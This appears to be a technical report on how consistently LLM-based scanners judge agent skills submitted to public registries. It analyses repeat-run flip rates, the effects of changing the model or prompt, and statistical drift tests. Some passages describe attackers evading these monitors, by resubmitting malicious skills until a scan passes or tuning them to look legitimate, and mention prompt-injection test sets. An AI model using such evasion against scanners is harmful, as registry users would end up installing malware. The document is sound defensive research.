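Flip rates vary widely between items, which an average doesn't show. In Yagubyan's test, 14 of the 29 tasks had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons. On the rest, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed.

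These two splits are partly circular, because both researchers sorted the items by how much their verdicts changed. In Ayyagari's design, an item counts as unstable if its verdict changes at least once in ten runs, so its flip rate can't be below 20%. The figure of about 40% still means that most unstable items had more than one stray verdict. Half of Gemini's unstable items had verdicts that split seven to three or closer.

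All four judges were about equally unpredictable on their unstable items, with rates between 34% and 40%, but the number of such items varied widely. Haiku's verdicts were unstable on only about 19 of the 5,000 comparisons, and Gemini's on about 625.

Yorke avoided the circularity by using a separate run to measure how clear each preference was. This measure, the margin, ranges from 0 (a tie) to 2 (a strong preference in both orders).

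| Margin in a separate run | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

A similar pattern appears when models search code for security flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a company that sells a code scanner, ran identical searches five times. Of the flaws that both the models and the company's own scanner reported, 85% turned up in every run, compared with only 14% of the models' additional reports, which are presumably more doubtful. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the test treated a report as new if it named a different line of the same file.

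If a registry's flip rate is 5%, the chance of a different verdict on the next scan therefore still varies by submission. Most submissions will get the same verdict however often the registry scans them, while a few have a nearly even chance of getting a different one.

### Agents that work in several steps

The judges above received all their material at once. Some scanners let the judge choose which files to open, and the closest large experiment to that setup tested coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 500 real software problems to fix. They combined three models, two programs for running them and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

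An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. Results on individual problems varied far more. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome changed between runs on more than a third of the problems.

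The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. In one run, it searched only the file it assumed was right, and its repair failed. In the other, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and fixed the problem.

Agents that look for flaws show the same instability. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran one such agent ten times on the same copy of Pillow, an image-processing library, and the agent reported between 125 and 147 flaws per run. Findings supported by several of the agent's judgements within a run appeared in all ten runs 73.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for findings supported by only one. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated its searches three times, and none of the models it tested gave fully consistent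 results.

### Whether flips are just honest uncertainty

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that a changed verdict may not be a fault. In their view, small numerical noise can change a verdict only if the judge rates the two options almost equally, so the change correctly shows that the options are close. A judge that always picked the same option in such cases would appear more confident than it is.

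The argument works well when the purpose is measurement. In Yorke's test, 105 outcomes changed between the first two runs, but 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score shifted by only about one point. In the safety test, no judge's overall result moved by more than one percentage point. The variation can even be useful. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of three varying verdicts on each summary, accuracy was 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points higher than with sampling turned off. Averages are less reliable when the things being compared are very close. Across three runs with the same setup, Yorke's judge ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

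A gate that must pass or block each skill gets no such benefit. Suppose a rescan changes the verdict on one malicious skill from "block" to "pass" and on one benign skill from "pass" to "block". The registry's overall pass rate stays the same, but users can now install the malicious skill, and blocking the benign one does nothing to protect them. Because the gate acts on a single verdict, it also can't use the uncertainty.

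Two answers can be equally good, in which case a judge that splits its votes between them is describing them accurately. But a skill that secretly uploads the user's files is malicious however unsure the judge is. The uncertainty comes from the judge's limits, and a better judge might have none.

Ayyagari's results also suggest that how close a call is depends on the judge as well as the item. Judges that read the same items flipped at rates that differed by a factor of 40, whereas the rates should have been about equal if ambiguous items were the only cause. Caching may explain part of that difference. Some flips were not close calls, since about 5% of Yorke's outcomes changed even at the widest margins. Each margin came from a single run, though, so some may have been wide by luck.

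### From benchmark answers to malicious tools

These experiments show that judges' verdicts vary, but the experiments' percentages don't apply directly to a registry. Most of the items are answers to ordinary questions, which the judge compares in pairs. A scanner usually checks a single submission against a rule instead.

A few studies come closer. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) classified 200 real agent skills twice at temperature zero, and 11 of them (5.5%) changed category, a rate similar to those of several of the chatbot judges. *MARS* (2026) had models assess malicious and harmless Windows and Linux programs ten times. Exact agreement across the runs ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the model, the type of program and how the system turned the model's findings into a verdict. However, these were compiled programs, and the malicious ones were presumably written to fool ordinary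 antivirus software rather than a language model.

The lack of an adversary in these experiments matters most. Most benchmark items are not borderline, and those that are became so by accident. An attacker can write a skill to look almost legitimate and keep revising it, so a registry's malicious submissions may include many more borderline items than a benchmark does. The rate of about 40% on unstable items is probably a better guide to those submissions than the 5% average, but nobody has measured either figure on skills that an attacker tuned against the judge.

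Repeating an identical input also can't measure how easily a change of wording would alter the judge's verdict. Mixtral 8x7B, the steadiest judge in the safety test, never changed a vote when given the same pair again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then gave it pairs of identical responses, except that one began with an apology for not being able to help. The judge should have called every pair a tie, but it rated the copy with the apology safer more often than the original, by a net 40 percentage points.

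## Repeated scans with the scanners that skill registries use

Yang and colleagues scanned the same agent skills three times with scanners that public registries use. The skills included some that real attackers had published. These conditions were closer to a registry's own than those of any of the benchmark experiments. On the hardest set, two of the four scanners that use a language model changed their verdict on more than half of the submissions.

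### Three scans of every skill

The study covers six scanners. ClawHub runs NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and its own rule engine, and a registry called SkillMD runs SkillSpector and Cisco's Skill Scanner. The other two, skill-vetter and skillscan-security, are community tools that no registry in the study has adopted. ClawHub's engine and skillscan-security use only fixed rules, so the repeat test covers the other four.

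The test set contains 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. (The abstract gives a total of 1,147, but the paper's tables add up to 1,477.) Researchers collected the skills in MalWild and one part of MalSkillBench from public registries. The attacks in the other five sets are artificial. Skill-Inject, for example, inserts 36 attack instructions into 20 ordinary skills to make 100 malicious ones.

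To limit costs, the team repeated the scans with only one model, Qwen3.6, which it ran on its own servers. It kept each scanner's default temperature, or the server's default if the scanner didn't set one. The table gives the share of skills whose verdict changed between block and pass at least once in three runs.

| Dataset | Malicious / benign skills | Skill Scanner | skill-vetter | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
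|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild | 95 / 34 | 16.3% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 64.3% |
| MalSkillBench, from registries | 148 / 19 | 2.4% | 10.2% | 42.2% | 31.9% |
| MalSkillBench, artificial | 150 / 150 | 6.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| OASB | 93 / 68 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 34.8% | 11.2% |
| SkillBench-1650 | 150 / 150 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| SkillTrustBench | 150 / 150 | 4.3% | 5.4% | 20.5% | 22.1% |
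| Skill-Inject | 100 / 20 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| All seven, weighted by size | 886 / 591 | about 5% | about 9% | about 27% | about 25% |

The two least consistent scanners are the two that ClawHub uses alongside its rule engine. It is unclear which of them is worse, because MalWild has only 129 skills, giving each of their rates there a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and SkillSpector did worse on three of the other sets. The gap in consistency between these two and Skill Scanner is much too large to be chance.

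If a skill's verdict changes over three runs, two runs give one verdict and the third gives the other, so two of the three pairs of runs differ. The chance that a rescan gives a different verdict from the first scan is therefore two-thirds of the figure in the table. Over all seven sets, that chance is about 3% for Skill Scanner and 18% for SkillSpector. On MalWild, it is 43% for AI-Infra-Guard.

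MalWild was the hardest dataset for every scanner, probably because its malicious and benign skills look alike. An earlier team had labelled all 34 of its benign skills malicious. Real attackers also write ambiguously. One skill in the MalSkillBench set offers to analyse lost bitcoin, but first tells the user to download a program called openclaw-agent or paste a script into a terminal. A judge could read that as an ordinary installation step or an attempt to install malware.

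Some skills seem inherently prone to inconsistent verdicts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* tested 200 skills and found that 18 changed category when the prompt was reworded. Seven of those 18 were among the 11 that had changed between identical runs, whereas the expected overlap would be about one if the two kinds of change were unrelated.

All of these submissions were skills. The rates for MCP tools could be quite different, because an MCP tool description is usually much shorter and has no folder of files for a judge to explore.

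### How errors swap places

Most of these changes barely affected F1, the measure that combines precision and recall. Yang and colleagues found that its standard deviation across runs exceeded 0.02 in only five of the 28 combinations of scanner and dataset.

F1 depends on how many mistakes a scanner makes, and it stays the same if the mistakes move to different skills. Suppose a registry scans ten malicious skills, A to J, and ten benign ones, K to T, three times:

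| Run | Malicious skills that pass | Benign skills that the scanner blocks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | K | 0.84 |
| 2 | C and D | L | 0.84 |
| 3 | E and F | M | 0.84 |

F1 doesn't move at all, yet nine of the 20 skills (45%) have received both verdicts.

AI-Infra-Guard's F1 on SkillTrustBench also varied little, at 0.865 with a standard deviation of 0.008, but its verdict changed on 22.1% of the skills. SkillSpector's F1 on the MalSkillBench skills from registries had a standard deviation of 0.016, and its verdict changed on 42.2% of them. The inconsistency showed clearly in F1 only for AI-Infra-Guard on MalWild, where the standard deviation was 0.061.

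### What three runs reveal about a single skill

Let p be a skill's pass probability, the chance that one scan of it ends in a pass. If runs are independent, all three pass with probability p³ and all three block with probability (1 − p)³. The chance of a mixed result is what remains:

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

This probability is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. Even a scanner that gave every skill a random verdict with even odds would therefore change only about 75% of its verdicts over three runs. AI-Infra-Guard's 64.3% on MalWild is not far from that limit.

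The formula doesn't show which skills are unstable. For SkillSpector's 57.4%, setting 3p(1 − p) equal to 0.574 gives p = 0.26 or p = 0.74, so every skill in MalWild might get one verdict about three-quarters of the time and the other about a quarter. But the same 57.4% would result if about 77% of the skills had an even chance of either verdict and the rest always got the same one (0.77 × 0.75 ≈ 0.574). Many mixtures in between fit equally well.

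A longer test could distinguish the two extremes, because over ten runs about 95% of the verdicts would change in the first case and about 76% in the second. The difference matters to a registry because extra scans can reveal which verdict is more likely for a skill with a pass probability of 0.26, whereas at 0.5, neither is.

The formula also explains why the averages hold steady. Each skill adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of skills blocked in a run, which is a third of what it adds to the expected number of changed verdicts. SkillSpector's verdict changed on 74 of the 129 MalWild skills, so the variance is about 25 and the standard deviation about five. Two scans could give different verdicts on dozens of skills, but the total number blocked would typically differ by only a handful.

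Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the changed verdicts were on malicious skills, but MalWild has only 34 benign skills, which implies a minimum. Even if SkillSpector's verdict changed on all of them, at least 40 of its 74 changes must have been on malicious skills. For AI-Infra-Guard, with 83 changes, the minimum is 49 of the 95 malicious skills. Each of those skills passed at least one of three scans, which is the result an attacker hopes to get by resubmitting.

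The true numbers are probably higher, since the verdicts probably didn't change for every benign skill. The same subtraction gives no useful minimum for the larger artificial sets, where half of the skills are benign. The published rates also can't show how many verdicts would change in a live registry, where nearly all submissions are benign and most are presumably less suspicious than MalWild's.

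### How each scanner reaches its verdict

The scanners differ in what they ask the model to do and in what they do with its answer.

Skill Scanner first applies fixed rules and analyzes how data moves through the skill's scripts. It then puts the skill's contents into a single prompt and asks the model for a list of findings, each with a severity. It merges this list with the findings from the rules, keeping the higher severity where they overlap. The model can therefore add a finding or raise its severity, but it can't remove anything the rules found. A single finding of high or critical severity blocks the skill.

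SkillSpector also starts with rules, a step that NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes as deterministic. Three analyses then use the model to look for particular problems in each file, such as a description that doesn't match the code. Another model pass then reviews all the findings, including those from the rules, and keeps only the ones it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. The remaining findings count towards the points total that decides the verdict.

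AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that works in three stages. It first searches the files to determine what the project does. Next, it compares SKILL.md with the code and writes up possible attacks and vulnerabilities. Finally, it reviews those findings, removes any it classifies as false alarms and merges duplicates. Each stage can take up to 80 steps. With Qwen3.6, the scan used about 306,000 tokens per skill, compared with about 11,000 for Skill Scanner.

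AI-Infra-Guard produces a safety score out of 100 but no verdict, so Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or less as a block. Reaching that threshold takes one high or critical finding, or two medium ones. A registry that used a different threshold would have different borderline skills and a different rate of changed verdicts.

The scanner skill-vetter is itself a skill. It gives a coding agent (Claude Code in this test) a procedure for checking another skill's source, files and permissions. The agent reads every file, assigns a risk level without totaling points, and decides whether to advise against installation.

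| Scanner | How the model is used | Separate pass that can drop findings | Condition for a block | Skills with changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Scanner | One prompt | Not in this test | One high or critical finding | about 5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent with a checklist | No | Agent advises against installing | about 9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent in three stages | Yes | Score of 60 or less | about 25% |
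| SkillSpector | Several analyses of each file | Yes | Score above 50 | about 27% |

The study counts SkillSpector's "caution" as a pass, so a skill that alternates between "safe" and "caution" appears unchanged in the table. Users who see those labels may therefore notice more variation than the study recorded.

### Which designs amplify variation

Yang and colleagues did not switch individual features on and off, so their results can only suggest why some scanners vary more than others. The most likely cause is an extra pass, present in both of the less consistent scanners, that can remove findings.

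On MalWild, SkillSpector's rules alone blocked 91 of the 95 malicious skills, and because the rules are deterministic, they should block the same ones each time. With Qwen3.6 added, SkillSpector blocked only 46, and its verdict changed across three runs on more than half of the set. The added model analyses can only contribute findings, so the losses must come from the review pass, which can remove them. A finding from a fixed rule may survive one run and disappear on the next if the model's confidence in it is close to the 0.6 cutoff.

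SkillSpector's model pass does reduce false positives, though. Across all seven sets, its rules alone blocked 17.3% of benign skills, and adding Qwen3.6 cut this to 7.0%. In Skill Scanner, the model can't discard a rule's finding, so adding it raised the false-positive rate from 12.0% to 17.8%. Skill Scanner's verdicts are consistent partly because it blocks the same harmless skills on every scan.

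Protection from deletion doesn't fully explain why Skill Scanner's verdicts are steady. Its rules alone blocked none of the 100 malicious skills in Skill-Inject, so there were no correct blocks to protect, but its verdict changed on only 2.5% of that set. Using a single prompt may help, because it leaves fewer steps at which two runs can diverge. It may also help that one serious finding is enough to block a skill. If a skill has three serious problems and the model has an independent 80% chance of reporting each one, it will report at least one on 99.2% of runs.

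Adding up points can make a scanner more sensitive to findings that come and go. Suppose a skill with a script always gets one high finding, worth 25 points, and has three possible medium findings, each worth 10 points and each appearing on 70% of runs. Under SkillSpector's scale, the skill needs at least two of the medium findings to be blocked:

| Medium findings that appear | Score after the 1.3 multiplier | Verdict | Share of runs |
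|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5 | Caution | 2.7% |
| 1 | 45.5 | Caution | 18.9% |
| 2 | 58.5 | Do not install | 44.1% |
| 3 | 71.5 | Do not install | 34.3% |

SkillSpector would block this skill on 78.4% of runs, and by the earlier formula its verdict would change within three runs about 51% of the time. Skill Scanner would block it every time because of the high-severity finding.

The comparison would reverse for a skill whose only finding is a high-severity one that appears on half of the runs. Skill Scanner would fail the skill on those runs and pass it on the rest, while SkillSpector would always pass it, because the skill's score there would never exceed 32.5. A cutoff makes verdicts vary only for skills whose scores fall near it. Open Agent AI Security, the documentation for a scanner that assesses whole agents, warns that its scores vary most between runs for targets in the middle of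 the scale, and that a label can change at a boundary without any real difference in security. If a registry blocks everything on one side of that boundary, the change determines whether a skill is blocked.

The cutoff is a less convincing explanation for AI-Infra-Guard, because a single high finding is enough for a block there too. Its several stages may matter more. Yang and colleagues analyzed scanner mistakes three times, using different models, and these analyses include 412 cases in which AI-Infra-Guard missed an attack. In 324 of them, the agent had noticed something related to the attack and later dismissed it. In 29 of those, the final report omitted the finding without explanation. These counts come from single runs, so they don't show how often the review stage reverses itself.

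A scanner that uses an agent can still be fairly consistent. skill-vetter also takes many steps and used about 95,000 tokens per skill with Qwen3.6, but its verdicts changed on only 9% of skills. It has no separate review stage, and its instructions to read every file may make two runs less likely to examine different evidence.

Accuracy probably explains part of why some scanners are more consistent than others, since a scanner that is nearly always right has little room to vary, but it can't explain all of it. On SkillTrustBench, Skill Scanner, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard had almost the same average F1, between 0.860 and 0.869, but their verdicts changed on 4.3%, 20.5% and 22.1% of the skills, respectively. Skill Scanner made about as many mistakes as the other two, but mostly the same ones on each run.

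The scanners' settings differ, which complicates all of these comparisons. A scanner that sets a low temperature will look steadier than one that uses the server's default, regardless of the rest of its design. The team also turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning for AI-Infra-Guard, because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds, but left it on for the other scanners. This may have made AI-Infra-Guard more or less consistent than it would normally be.

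Qwen3.6 may also be a poor match for SkillSpector, which caught far more malicious skills with either of the other two models in the study. If those models judge SkillSpector's findings with more confidence, its verdicts may change less often. The researchers ran skill-vetter three times with all three models when they tested a revised prompt, but they published only averages and standard deviations, which can't show how many verdicts changed.

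Skill Scanner would be a good tool for testing whether the review pass is the main cause of variation. Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an optional "meta-analyzer", a second use of the model that filters out likely false positives. The team left it off, but someone could scan the same skills repeatedly with it on and off, using the same model and temperature. If the review pass is the main cause, many more verdicts should change between repeated scans when it is on.

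### Evidence from the scanners' own projects

Cisco has measured Skill Scanner's consistency itself and, according to Yang and colleagues, reports in its documentation that 14% of skills changed verdict over five runs at temperature zero. If the runs were independent, this corresponds to between 8% and 11% of skills changing verdict over three runs.

That is about twice the rate that Yang and colleagues found for Skill Scanner over all seven datasets, but lower than the 16.3% they found for it on MalWild. Differences in the skills and models could easily explain the gap. The experiments with general-purpose judges had suggested that a temperature of zero is not enough to make a real skill scanner repeatable, and Cisco's result confirms this.

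Cisco's option to keep only majority findings could reduce the variation, but users have to turn it on. The commands that Yang and colleagues list don't include it, so their rates are for single analyses.

A SkillSpector user complained in a public issue that the scanner runs its model analyses without controlling sampling, so its published recommendation can't be reproduced. Yang and colleagues cite the issue as an explanation for inconsistent verdicts. The settings listed in NVIDIA's documentation are consistent with the complaint, since users can choose the provider and model but not the temperature or seed. A user who runs the model locally could still set a default temperature on the server.

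SkillSpector's verdicts could still change even if the sampling were fixed. One of its rules looks up known vulnerabilities in an online database and falls back to offline data if the network is unavailable. A vulnerable dependency counts as a high finding, so a failed lookup could lower a skill's score by 25 points, or 32.5 if it has a script. If the language model is unavailable, the scan can finish with the rules alone. SkillSpector records this in its output, but a registry that stores only the recommendation would lose the explanation for a changed verdict.

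### Findings that appear only once

Verdicts change because the findings behind them change. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Snyk's test of repeated code searches, measured findings directly. It used ordinary code rather than malicious skills, but skill scanners must also read code and decide what to report.

Snyk ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, for 250 runs in all, and compared the results with the 44 findings of its own scanner. The models also reported 161 distinct findings that were not among those 44, and 80 of these appeared in only one of five identical runs.

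The amount of variation depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort reported only five additional findings, and each appeared in at least two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort reported 60, of which 37 appeared only once. Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost more than five times as much per run as Opus 4.6 at medium effort but was less consistent. It repeated 74.3% of its matches with the reference list in all five runs, while Opus 4.6 repeated all of its matches.

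A finding that appears in only one run out of five can change the verdict on a skill, unless the scanner already has ample reason to block it. For a skill with a SkillSpector score of 45.5, one extra high-severity finding would raise the score to 78 and change the verdict from "caution" to "do not install". The publisher would then get a report about a problem that four other scans might not find.

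A finding that isn't on Snyk's reference list may still be correct, because the list is not an independent measure of the truth. In one project, all 25 model runs reported a database query that an attacker could manipulate. Snyk's scanner had missed it, and the company concluded that the models were probably right. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw in a function that only prints the query and returns an empty list. The query never reaches a database, so all 25 reports were wrong.

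## Verdict changes when the model, prompt or rules are replaced

The variation described so far came from scanners that nobody altered between runs. Drift is a change in verdicts after someone alters the scanner. Measuring it requires comparing two versions of the scanner, where a version consists of the model, prompt, rules, settings and serving software.

### What can change

A registry may pick a new model, or the provider may force the change. Some model names are aliases, which a provider can point to a newer model without any change in the registry's requests. Providers also retire models, and the registry then has to switch to another. A new model may also lack the temperature setting, as Tamba notes of recent Claude Opus models, so an upgrade could change how much verdicts vary between runs as well as the verdicts themselves.

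Developers also edit a scanner's prompt and fixed rules. *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages*, the download page for Cisco's Skill Scanner, links to guides for adjusting the scan policy and writing new rules, so two registries running the same release may apply different policies and rules. Changing the severity of a single rule can change many verdicts. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. The rule has medium severity, which doesn't block a skill by itself. If the developers raised it to a blocking level, the scanner would catch more attacks but also reject all the benign skills the rule matches.

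*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) measured the effect of changing only the rules by applying revised grading criteria to 800 stored records of AI agents handling airline tasks. The revision changed 77 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

Raising a scanner's limit on input size could change its verdicts even if the model, prompt and rules stay the same. For 66 of the attacks that Skill Scanner missed, Yang and colleagues found no trace of the attack in its findings. In 39 of those cases, the skill's instructions exceeded the limit, so the scanner had left them out of the model's input.

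Even error handling can affect a verdict. The scanner went from NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.8.1* (2026), whose release notes are dated 6 August, to NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.2* (2026) by 10 August. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.8.2* (2026) changed the check for poisoned MCP tool descriptions so that the scanner asks the model once more after a badly formatted reply, which had previously made the scan fail. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.1* (2026) added retries after lost connections, and version 2.9.2 extended the formatting retries to the other model analyses, including the review pass that can delete findings. A finding lost to a formatting error in one release may therefore count towards the score in the next. Yang and colleagues tested version 2.1.5, so their rates may not hold for later releases.

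### The same scanner with three models

Yang and colleagues ran each of the four language-model scanners with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. Results differed most between models on MalWild, the set of real skills that also produced the most run-to-run variation. The table gives F1 on that set.

| Scanner | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Scanner | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.503 |
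| SkillSpector | 0.634 | 0.851 | 0.931 |
| skill-vetter | 0.892 | 0.910 | 0.720 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.793 | 0.159 | 0.592 |

AI-Infra-Guard caught 69 of the 95 malicious skills with Qwen3.6 and only 9 with DeepSeek-V4. No model was best for every scanner. GPT-5.4 produced SkillSpector's highest score and Skill Scanner's lowest, so a registry can't choose a judge model based on results from a different scanner.

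Changing the model can also make a scanner block far more benign skills while barely changing the share of malicious ones it catches. Across all seven datasets, skill-vetter caught 93.0% of malicious skills with Qwen3.6 and 94.6% with GPT-5.4, but the share of benign skills it blocked rose from 6.3% to 30.8%. At those rates, a registry with 10,000 benign skills would block about 2,450 more of them with GPT-5.4.

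Each figure comes from a single run, and AI-Infra-Guard used Qwen3.6 with reasoning turned off. That combination averaged 0.729 on MalWild in the repeat test, so the run that scored 0.793 was fairly lucky, but variation of that size can't explain a drop to 0.159.

The three models come from different companies, so the comparison shows how much a scanner's verdicts depend on its model, but not how much they drift when a registry moves to the next version of the same model.

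### A revised prompt

Yang and colleagues also rewrote part of skill-vetter's prompt after finding that the judge often identified an attack and then dismissed it, for example because the skill contained no executable code. One new block of instructions forbids such dismissals. Another tells the judge to look for evidence in the files before rejecting a skill, and not to rely on hypothetical misuse.

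They tested both prompts on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills from MalSkillBench that they had not used before. The table gives the number of benign skills blocked, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 19.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | 8.7 |

With GPT-5.4, the new prompt removed about 58 false positives. Keeping the old prompt and switching to Qwen3.6 would have removed about 54, so changing the prompt reduced false positives about as much as changing the model would have. The number of attacks GPT-5.4 missed also fell, from 10.7 to 6.3.

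The new prompt's benefit depended on the model. On SkillSafetyBench, a dataset the earlier analysis had not used, the prompt cut GPT-5.4's misses from 52.3 to 32.3 out of 154. Qwen3.6's misses rose from 109.3 to 114.3, a difference small enough to be noise.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, rates changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update and advises testing each change separately first. Based on the figures in the table, for example, a registry that switched directly from Qwen3.6 with the original prompt to GPT-5.4 with the revised one would see false positives fall from 12.7 to 8.7 and might conclude that little had changed. If someone later restored the old prompt, false positives would jump to about 66.

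### Successive versions of one model

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried the hosted models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again that June. They found large differences between the two dates in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. More recent studies compare successive versions of a model used as a judge. None of them scanned agent tools, but several used the judge as a gate, passing or rejecting items based on a cut-off score.

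*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest shifts. Guo had 20 models rate papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from 1 to 4, and counted a 3 or 4 as an acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about seven months earlier. The gap between an earlier and a later Gemini model was 53 points on 60 papers.

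Run-to-run variation can't explain those gaps. On a smaller sample, 15 of 22 papers went from accept to reject between the two Opus versions, and none went the other way. Rerunning either version changed the verdict on only one paper.

The share accepted changed unevenly from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the smaller sample, Opus 4.7 46%, Opus 4.8 54%, Opus 5 17% and Opus 5.5 12%. Guo compared eleven pairs of consecutive generations from three companies, and in five pairs the share accepted changed by 12 percentage points or less.

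To find the cause, Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each Opus version rate both sets. Replacing the older version's reviews with the newer one's lowered the share of papers accepted by an average of 35 percentage points. When the reviews were rewritten in neutral language, the newer ones listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older ones 12. A third model checked a sample against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's weaknesses and 87% of the older one's, so the newer version was mostly reporting more real problems. A tool scanner that adds up findings could drift in the same way, because a more thorough model would push more skills over an unchanged threshold.

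A newer judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had models grade 977 student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Average scores shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

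If a new model shifted every score by the same amount, a registry could correct for it by moving its threshold. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found changes that moving the threshold would not fix. They scored research proposals with successive versions of three open models. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which changed their order. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific criticisms of each. When the order changes, Zhang and Yang advise rescoring everything with the new judge or keeping the old one. They would not deploy a judge whose scores bunch together like Mistral's.

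Even a mostly uniform shift can be hard to correct. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 33% of the proposals moved to the other side of the cut-off. Recalibrating the scores reduced that share to 19%.

Other updates have little measurable effect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive MiniMax models on three sets of paired answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. The verdicts may still have changed, because two equally accurate judges can make different mistakes. Ayyagari used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to rank ten chatbots, and the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs, compared with about 2 for two runs of the same version.

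With effects ranging from almost nothing to half of all verdicts, a registry can't predict the result of an update from the version number.

### Model names, retirement and silent changes

Many providers offer dated snapshots, which are names meant to refer permanently to one release. A snapshot protects a registry from an alias that is switched to a different release, but the provider can still change how it delivers the same model. *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes this kind of change from replacing the model behind a name. Changes in delivery, such as serving a quantised copy, can also alter verdicts. After either kind of change, nothing in an earlier test result shows that it is out of date.

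Providers don't always announce such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, it requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the candidate tokens. It reported a change only when these probabilities moved far outside their usual range, and found 37. Of these, 34 affected open models, whose published weights can't change. A registry that chooses an open model for stability therefore has to run it on its own machines or keep checking the provider. The study doesn't show how many of the changes would have altered a verdict.

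Some providers return a fingerprint with each answer, a code that identifies the system that produced it. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked the fingerprint on every call to its DeepSeek judge, and warns that without one, a fixed model name can't rule out a silent change. Silent changes matter to auditors because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using.

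A registry can also detect changes itself by scanning a few fixed submissions on a schedule. Sunkavalli had every judge grade the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of the study. The provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through, and the checks caught this because all 12 requests failed. A registry would need to scan each submission several times per check, since a single changed verdict could be noise.

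Sunkavalli never got Sonnet 4's scores for the English half of the study. Ayyagari had to drop a comparison of two Gemini Pro versions because the cloud platform withdrew the older one. Registries could also lose access to a model, and then nobody could measure how consistent it was or rerun its old decisions.

### Telling drift from noise

A registry can compare two versions of a scanner by running both on the same labelled set of tools. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of drift, the share of cases in a fixed test set whose outcome differs between versions.

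Suppose a registry scans 500 tools once with each version:

| | New version passes | New version blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 340 | 30 |
| Old version blocks | 10 | 120 |

The 460 tools with unchanged verdicts reveal nothing about the direction of any drift, so McNemar's test uses only the other 40. If the update made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would be close to 20 and 20. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

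(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 2 of 1,000 comparisons (p ≈ 0.002). The new version is almost certainly stricter on this set.

The test can't show how many of the 40 changes are due to drift, because McNemar's statistic is 10 whether the old version's verdicts are noisy or stable. To estimate that number, the registry needs repeat runs of the old version. If two of those runs disagree on 36 of the 500 tools, noise alone would produce about 40 changes, and only the uneven split points to drift. If they disagree on just 4, drift probably explains most of the 40.

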